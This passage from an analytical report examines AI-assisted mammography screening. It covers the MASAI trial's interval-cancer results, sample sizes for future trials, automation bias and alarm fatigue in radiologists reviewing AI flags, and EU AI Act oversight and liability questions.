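If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and overdiagnosed cancers count towards it as much as dangerous ones.

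Some coverage overstated the trial's results. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI had been shown for the first time to improve breast cancer patients' outcomes. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez treated the 12% fall as a real improvement, though he noted that the trial had not evaluated long-term outcomes. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel correctly called the fall nonsignificant. But the panel also saw signs of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis because most of the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which would be true of most overdiagnosed cancers too.

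### What kinds of cancer the extra ones were

The 2025 and 2026 papers together provide a better test. If the AI helped radiologists catch dangerous cancers early, each extra dangerous cancer found at screening should mean roughly one fewer in the next two years. The totals, and the interval cancer counts in the last two rows below, come from adding and subtracting the published figures.

| Type of cancer | Found at screening (AI / control) | Interval cancers (AI / control) | Both together (AI / control) |
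|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, faster-growing types | 98 / 77 | 43 / 59 | 141 / 136 |
| Other invasive, mostly Luminal A | 172 / 140 | 32 / 30 | 204 / 170 |
| In situ | 68 / 45 | 7 / 4 | 75 / 49 |
| All | 338 / 262 | 82 / 93 | 420 / 355 |

Radiologists with AI found 21 more faster-growing cancers at screening than radiologists without it, and 16 fewer appeared afterwards (43 against 59). They also found 55 more slow-growing invasive and in situ cancers at screening, but the number of these appearing afterwards did not fall. The benefit may therefore lie in only a little more than a quarter of the extra cancers found. This is tentative, because chance alone would produce a gap like the one between 43 and 59 about one time in eight.

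Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group over the whole period. An excess this large would rarely arise by chance. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen or later, or never. The next round of screening should help to distinguish between cancers found early and those that would never have been found. If the AI group then has fewer cancers than the other group, many of the extra ones were found early. Lång and colleagues expect something like this if a more sensitive method clears a backlog of undetected cancers the first time a service uses it.

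The evidence from tumour grades is mixed. Hernström and colleagues stress that the AI group had no more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless. That is reassuring, and better than in Fenton's study, where older computer-aided detection was associated with more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers in MASAI were grade 1, the least aggressive grade.

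The measure closest to what Webb and colleagues recommend is the number of tumours larger than 2 centimetres, whether found at screening or afterwards. The AI group had fewer of these than the control group (82 versus 96), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

MASAI also found more triple-negative cancers with AI than without it (16 against 6) and fewer lobular ones (31 against 40). The Gelsenkirchen results, from almost the same software, would suggest the opposite. The radiologists' own reading may explain part of this difference, but the conflict is a good reason not to base policy on small subgroups from either study.

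### What carries over to a third reader

MASAI showed that a screening service could cut human reading without missing many more cancers. That result is less relevant to the additional review, which keeps both readers and adds work and recalls. Those additions are justified only if the review reduces interval cancers or advanced disease, and MASAI did not prove such a reduction.

MASAI's saving in work and near-constant number of false alarms do not apply to adding a third reader, and its 29% gain in detection is a poor guide to what a third reader would find. Hernström and colleagues contrast that gain with gains of 4% to 5% in Stockholm and Hungary, and suggest that the software or the way radiologists used it may explain the difference. Their Stockholm figure is for one radiologist plus AI; with AI as a third reader, the gain there was 8%. In MASAI, a radiologist could consider the AI's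 mark before anyone had made a decision, whereas a third reader must overturn the decision of two colleagues. It seems plausible that correct flags are easier to accept in MASAI's arrangement, but no trial has compared the two directly.

MASAI does provide good evidence, relevant to a third reader, that radiologists working with AI can find cancers that double reading would have missed at that screen. The radiologists also kept their own judgement to some extent. Although instructed to recall women with the top 1% of scores, they recalled only 39% of them. In the interim analysis, 72% of the women they recalled from this group had cancer.

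MASAI had about one fewer interval cancer for every seven extra cancers found at screening. The additional review found from 0.3 extra cancers per 1,000 women in Stockholm to 1.0 in Aberdeen. If MASAI's ratio held, a very rough forecast is that the review would reduce interval cancers by about 3% to 8%. This is highly uncertain because MASAI's own results are compatible with no reduction.

### How many women a trial would need

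Suppose a trial randomly assigned women to double reading alone or to double reading plus additional review, and aimed to detect a 10% fall in interval cancers. MASAI's control rate of 1.76 per 1,000 would fall to 1.584. With the usual standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% risk of a false positive, the number of women in each group is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

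Here p₁ is 0.00176 and p₂ is 0.001584, which gives about 845,000 women per group, or 1.7 million in all. That is 16 times the size of MASAI. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in interval cancers | Women per group | Women in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 10% | 845,000 | 1.7 million |
| 12%, as in MASAI | 580,000 | 1.2 million |
| 20% | 200,000 | 400,000 |

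Even a 10% reduction in interval cancers may be optimistic. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. To reduce the total by 10%, the third radiologist would have to catch between a third and a half of those, and the London arbitrators overruled most of the AI's correct flags on cancers that surfaced later. MRI can reduce interval cancers much more than another reading of the mammogram can. In the Dutch DENSE trial, they were half as common among women invited to have an MRI.

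A trial needs fewer women when the gap between screens is longer, because more interval cancers appear. The London data showed about 3 per 1,000 women over three years. Detecting a 10% fall from that rate would take about 500,000 women per group. The EDITH trial, which does not test the additional review, will have 220,000 per group. That is enough to detect a fall of about 15%, or a slightly larger one once the analysis allows for assigning whole clinic days.

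A more efficient trial would run the AI on every mammogram and randomly assign only the women whom two readers had cleared and the AI had flagged. Half would get the additional review, and the rest would get the result of double reading, as they do now. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the tenth of mammograms with Transpara's top score contained 45% of later interval cancers. The interval cancer rate among flagged women would then be about 7.9 per 1,000, and a 10% fall across the whole programme would mean a fall to 6.2 among them. Detecting that difference would take about 35,000 flagged women per group, which would require screening about 710,000 women.

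The drawback is that the service would knowingly leave half the flags unexamined. It could defend this while nobody knows whether the extra recalls do more good than harm, and women in the control group would still get today's standard care. But the software would have marked a real cancer in some of them, and the service would need to tell women of that possibility before they agreed to take part.

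## Whether the third radiologist exercises real oversight

Every service that uses the additional review can promise women, as NHS Grampian did, that a human makes the final decision. But the radiologist who makes it may exercise little judgement, or may exercise judgement without improving the result.

### Three meanings of oversight

In the weakest sense, oversight means that the AI cannot recall a woman by itself. An inspector could confirm this from the workflow and the software's logs. All the live services would meet this standard, but so would a service whose reviewer accepted every flag without looking.

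Oversight in a stronger sense means that the radiologist judges the mammogram independently and is free to overrule the AI. A high rate of overruling, as in Hungary and Aberdeen, is not enough to prove this. A better test would give reviewers a mix of flags known to be right or wrong and check whether their decisions depend on what the images show. Another would have several people judge the same flags separately. The Hungarian clinic did this but did not publish how often they agreed.

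In the third sense, oversight is real if the radiologist's judgement improves the result. Reviewers easily do better than a rule of recalling every flagged woman. A harder test is to compare them with a rule that recalls the same number of women, choosing those with the highest AI scores. If that rule found as many cancers, the reviewers would have added work without finding more cancers. None of the live services appears to have published this comparison, and a full answer would also require counting the cancers later diagnosed in women whose flags the reviewers overruled.

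### How far wrong advice sways a reader

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the American scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

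AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a real AI system. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues shifted 30% of the system's grades by one step without telling the six radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade first, they followed the false grade in 36% of cases. When they graded the mammogram before seeing the AI's grade, they switched to the false grade in 34%. Both figures roughly halved when the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, but every radiologist saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

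These figures probably overstate the risk that an additional reviewer will accept false flags. The radiologists in both experiments saw advice that was right at least 70% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. An additional reviewer soon learns that the flags are nearly always wrong.

Two other experiments suggest that readers are more easily swayed when the AI does not flag a mammogram than when it does. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested double reading and consensus discussion on 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, read the set without AI and again six weeks later with it. With AI, they recalled fewer healthy women (53 instead of 124) but also fewer women with cancer (284 instead of 307). Individual readers changed from "suspicious"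 to "clear" 168 times, including 57 times when the woman had cancer, and from "clear" to "suspicious" only six times.

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues found the same pattern among ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. On 14 cancers that Lunit's AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these healthy mammograms. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious in it unaided, but only two did once the AI had outlined three areas and given them low scores. The low scores may have reassured them. All the readers did the unaided round first, so the order could have contributed to either the fall in sensitivity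 or the rise in specificity.

This is a strong argument for hiding the AI's result from the first two readers. If they can't see the result, a missing flag can't reassure them.

The additional reviewer sees only flagged mammograms, but the absence of AI marks on the rest of the breast could still mislead them. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the marked areas and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They were also more accurate overall, so the narrower search helped. It would not help when the AI correctly flags a woman with cancer but marks the wrong place, as it did in 36 of the overruled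 London cases.

### When the second reader knows who went first

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), by Eloïse Sossavi and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether radiologists treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists in Strasbourg each acted as second reader for the same 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, the first reader was randomly assigned to be either an AI system or one of five other radiologists. Whether the second reader was told which it was was randomized separately. The first reader's marks always appeared as plain boxes, so their style did not reveal whether the AI or a radiologist had made them. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add marks, and that decision was final.

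The researchers counted each breast separately, which gave 1,760 decisions:

| First reader's result | Number | What the second reader did |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | Overturned 193 (49%) |
| Missed cancer | 52 | Found 20 (38%) |
| Correctly marked cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 (4%) |
| Correctly cleared | 998 | Raised a false alarm in 55 (6%) |

After adjustment for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. Second readers who knew whether the first reader was AI or human corrected an error in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% for those who didn't. The paper's abstract attributes this difference to learning that the first reader was AI, but its results section attributes it to learning the first reader's identity, whether AI or human.

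Sossavi and colleagues see healthy scepticism towards AI, but the AI's errors may have been easier to recognise than a colleague's. The second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on harmless masses. If a larger share of a colleague's false alarms were hard to recognise, readers would correct the AI more often without being more sceptical of it.

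The 13 dismissed cancers are more relevant to the additional review. The AI had marked all 13, and the second readers never dismissed a cancer that a colleague had marked. They knew the mark came from AI in only seven of the 13 cases, so distrust of the software can't explain the other six unless they guessed the source. Most of the 13 were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. A likelier explanation is that the AI found some cancers that people struggle to recognise even when a box surrounds them. The London arbitrators' decisions also support this explanation.

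Unlike in live screening, almost four in ten women in the experiment had cancer, and the readers had no earlier mammograms. One author worked for the company that makes the AI. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

### When 99 flags in 100 are false

The third radiologist may also dismiss AI flags too readily, which *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. Alarm fatigue may be one cause, since people who hear many false alarms may stop paying attention to the true ones. Stockholm's low recall rate for AI-only flags and Aberdeen's half-minute reviews could reflect either alarm fatigue or good judgement.

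An additional reviewer's list contains about as few recognised cancers as an ordinary screening list, as the figures from the live services show:

| Service | Cancers found by double reading, per 100 women | Cancers found by additional review or discussion, per 100 AI-only flags |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, live phase | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Aberdeen | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Stockholm | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Gelsenkirchen | 0.7 | 1.2 |

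Screening radiologists clear about 99 of every 100 women, so they are used to cancer being as rare as it is among the flagged cases. But the third radiologist sees only mammograms that the AI has flagged, and must repeatedly decide that the flag is wrong. This may teach them to disregard it, which reading unmarked mammograms would not.

The share of cancers in a list seems to change how people read it. The mammograms in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment came from ordinary screening, where the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy ones. When the study radiologists read the same mammograms without AI, in a list where half the women had cancer, they recalled 81% and 33%. Part of the difference may come from the missing earlier images. But it suggests that a stricter AI threshold might both save work and improve the review, because a reviewer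 who finds a cancer in every 40 flags instead of every 120 may take each flag more seriously.

Services could check for fatigue with data they already hold. If a reviewer's recall rate falls during a long session, or after a run of false flags, while the AI scores stay level, fatigue is the likely explanation. No service appears to have published such an analysis.

### Whether the first two readers relax

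The first two readers might read less carefully once they know that AI and a third radiologist will check the mammograms they clear. The live studies of the additional review cannot measure this complacency, because they compare the cancers found by double reading with the extra cancers the additional review finds in the same women. If the first two readers miss a cancer they would once have caught, the baseline is one cancer lower. If the additional reviewer then finds it, it counts as a success for the AI.

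In Hungary, double reading found more cancers per 1,000 women in live use than in the pilot, which gives no sign of complacency. This comparison is only weak evidence, though, because the women, sites and readers' workloads also changed.

A service could get a cleaner answer by randomly choosing which clinic days have the additional review. The first two readers would have to know which days those were, because otherwise they would read the same way every day. The service would then compare how many cancers those two readers found with and without the review. If double reading normally finds 9 cancers per 1,000 women, detecting a 10% decline would take about 164,000 women in each group, by the formula from the previous section. Detecting a 5% decline would take about 670,000 in each.

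### Design choices that could help

Hiding the region the AI marked until the additional reviewer has looked at the whole mammogram would counter the narrowed search that Gommers and colleagues saw. The reviewer still wouldn't be fully independent, because only mammograms the AI flagged reach the review. A service could mix in some unflagged mammograms, though this would mean more reading. Evidence is mixed on whether forming an opinion first makes reviewers less likely to defer to the AI. In Pesapane's study, the AI swayed radiologists almost as often when they had already given their own opinion, while the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's experiment rarely changed theirs. Recording the reviewer's first impression would at least show how often the mark changed it.

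**One reviewer or several.** Take the 1,000 flags from the invented example in the first section, where 16 women had cancer and a single reviewer recalled eight of them and 32 healthy women. If three reviewers of the same ability judged every case separately, the result would depend on the rule for combining their opinions:

| Rule (illustrative) | Cancers found | False alarms | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
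| One reviewer decides | 8 | 32 | 1,000 |
| At least two of three must agree | 8 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Any one of three can recall | 14 | 93 | 3,000 |

Both benefits would be smaller than calculated, because the arithmetic treats reviewers' errors as unrelated. Reviewers tend to overlook the same faint cancers and worry about the same harmless shadows. Both benefits can also disappear if a senior colleague speaks first in a discussion, which is a reason to record each opinion beforehand.

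Experienced radiologists are better at resisting wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainees written descriptions of invented cases. When a misleading AI estimate accompanied a cancer, junior trainees chose the right next step 48% of the time instead of 92%, while senior trainees did no worse than usual. The main risk in the additional review, though, is that radiologists reject correct advice and miss cancers, and experience may not prevent that. The researchers caution that senior doctors sometimes dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with what they already think. The London arbitrators were experienced, and they rejected most of the AI's flags on cancers that were diagnosed later.

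**Audits of overruled flags.** At the London rate, a random sample of 100 overruled flags would include only about four women with cancer. It would be more efficient to wait until cancers are later diagnosed, mix those women's earlier flagged mammograms with similar ones from women who stayed well, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes to judge them all.

A service could also add old mammograms with known cancers to the third radiologist's queue, choosing ones that two readers had cleared and the AI had correctly marked. Without waiting years for outcomes, it could use 100 of them to estimate how often its reviewers accept a correct flag, to within about ten percentage points.

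Adding 100 test cases with cancer to Aberdeen's 1,345 flags would have raised the share with cancer from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 13. Reviewers would probably have noticed the change and recalled more women. Several services could avoid this by each adding one test case per 100 flags and pooling the results. They would need safeguards to keep the test images out of real patients' records.

Seeding the first two readers' lists with cancers, ideally ones that the AI misses, would test for complacency too, because nobody looks again at a mammogram that both the readers and the AI have passed over. In the London data, 371 women had a cancer that surfaced after the original screen. For between 53% and 67% of them, neither the two original readers nor the AI had flagged the mammogram. (The range reflects the unknown overlap between the second reader's flags and the AI's.) Many of those cancers were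 probably invisible at the time, so reading more cleared mammograms would find few of them. But if the first two readers relaxed, they would overlook additional cancers, and nobody would look again at the ones that the AI also failed to flag.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

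These duties cover the first two meanings of oversight better than the third. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to reduce risks to health, but no one has to measure whether the human's decisions improve the outcome. The article also mentions the risk of relying on AI too much, but not the risk of relying on it too little. A service could therefore have all the required controls in place and still overrule almost every correct flag.

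As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Companies may also keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before that date, as long as its design does not change significantly. Breast AI changes often, so this exemption may not last long for any one product. The Act does not govern how hospitals in Scotland and England use AI, because they are outside the EU.

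It is uncertain whether Article 14 will ever apply directly to mammography software. During negotiations on the amendment, some lawmakers wanted to move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that these devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose its meaningful obligations. The final text left medical devices where they were, according to *Artificial intelligence* by Team-NB, the association of bodies that certify them. But the text lets the European Commission limit the Act where device law has similar requirements, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

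The Commission's separate proposal to reform medical device law has not yet been enacted, but it would still make the move. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the Commission could later bring back specific requirements. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that the two laws duplicate. It asked the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices, and it wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices (Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, responded that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

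### Liability

A radiologist who overrules an AI flag leaves a record that a lawyer can use if the woman later has cancer. In an American experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge fictional lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it, compared with about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the lung cancer, the share rose from about 64% to 79%.

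If real juries think the same way, the safest course for an American radiologist is to accept doubtful flags, which would raise the number of false alarms. Participants in the experiment were more lenient when they learned how often the AI's flags were wrong. In an additional review, about 99 in 100 flags are wrong, so a service that kept records of its false flags, and of each reviewer's reason for overruling one, would give its radiologists a much better defence. These were mock cases about other kinds of scan, though, and the results may not carry over to countries where a health service or insurer pays the claim and no jury hears it.

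Fear of lawsuits has evidently not made European reviewers accept most flags. It might still affect their decisions in the few doubtful cases, and a screening service should want those decisions to depend on the woman's chance of cancer.

### What women and readers want

Women tend to favour having AI as an extra check with a human in charge, as in the additional review. In a 2025 survey of 518 patients at an American breast imaging centre, Bersu Ozcan and colleagues found that 71% wanted AI as a second reader, while only about 4% would accept a reading by AI alone. If the AI found something abnormal, 89% would want a radiologist to review it. Very few women in Aberdeen opted out, though that is weaker evidence of approval than a direct answer.

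Such surveys measure support for having a human make the decision, but not for how the human makes it. A woman who wants a radiologist to check the AI's flag presumably expects a careful look and may also assume that the radiologist is usually right. A service could count how many flags its reviewers overrule and how many of the women affected are later found to have cancer, and give her those figures.

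Swedish breast radiologists also mostly favour using AI in screening, but they disagree about who should be liable when it contributes to a decision. When Charlotte Högberg, Stefan Larsson and Kristina Lång surveyed them in 2023, 38 of the 47 who replied were positive or somewhat positive. A third saw substantial risks, and another third were unsure about the risks.
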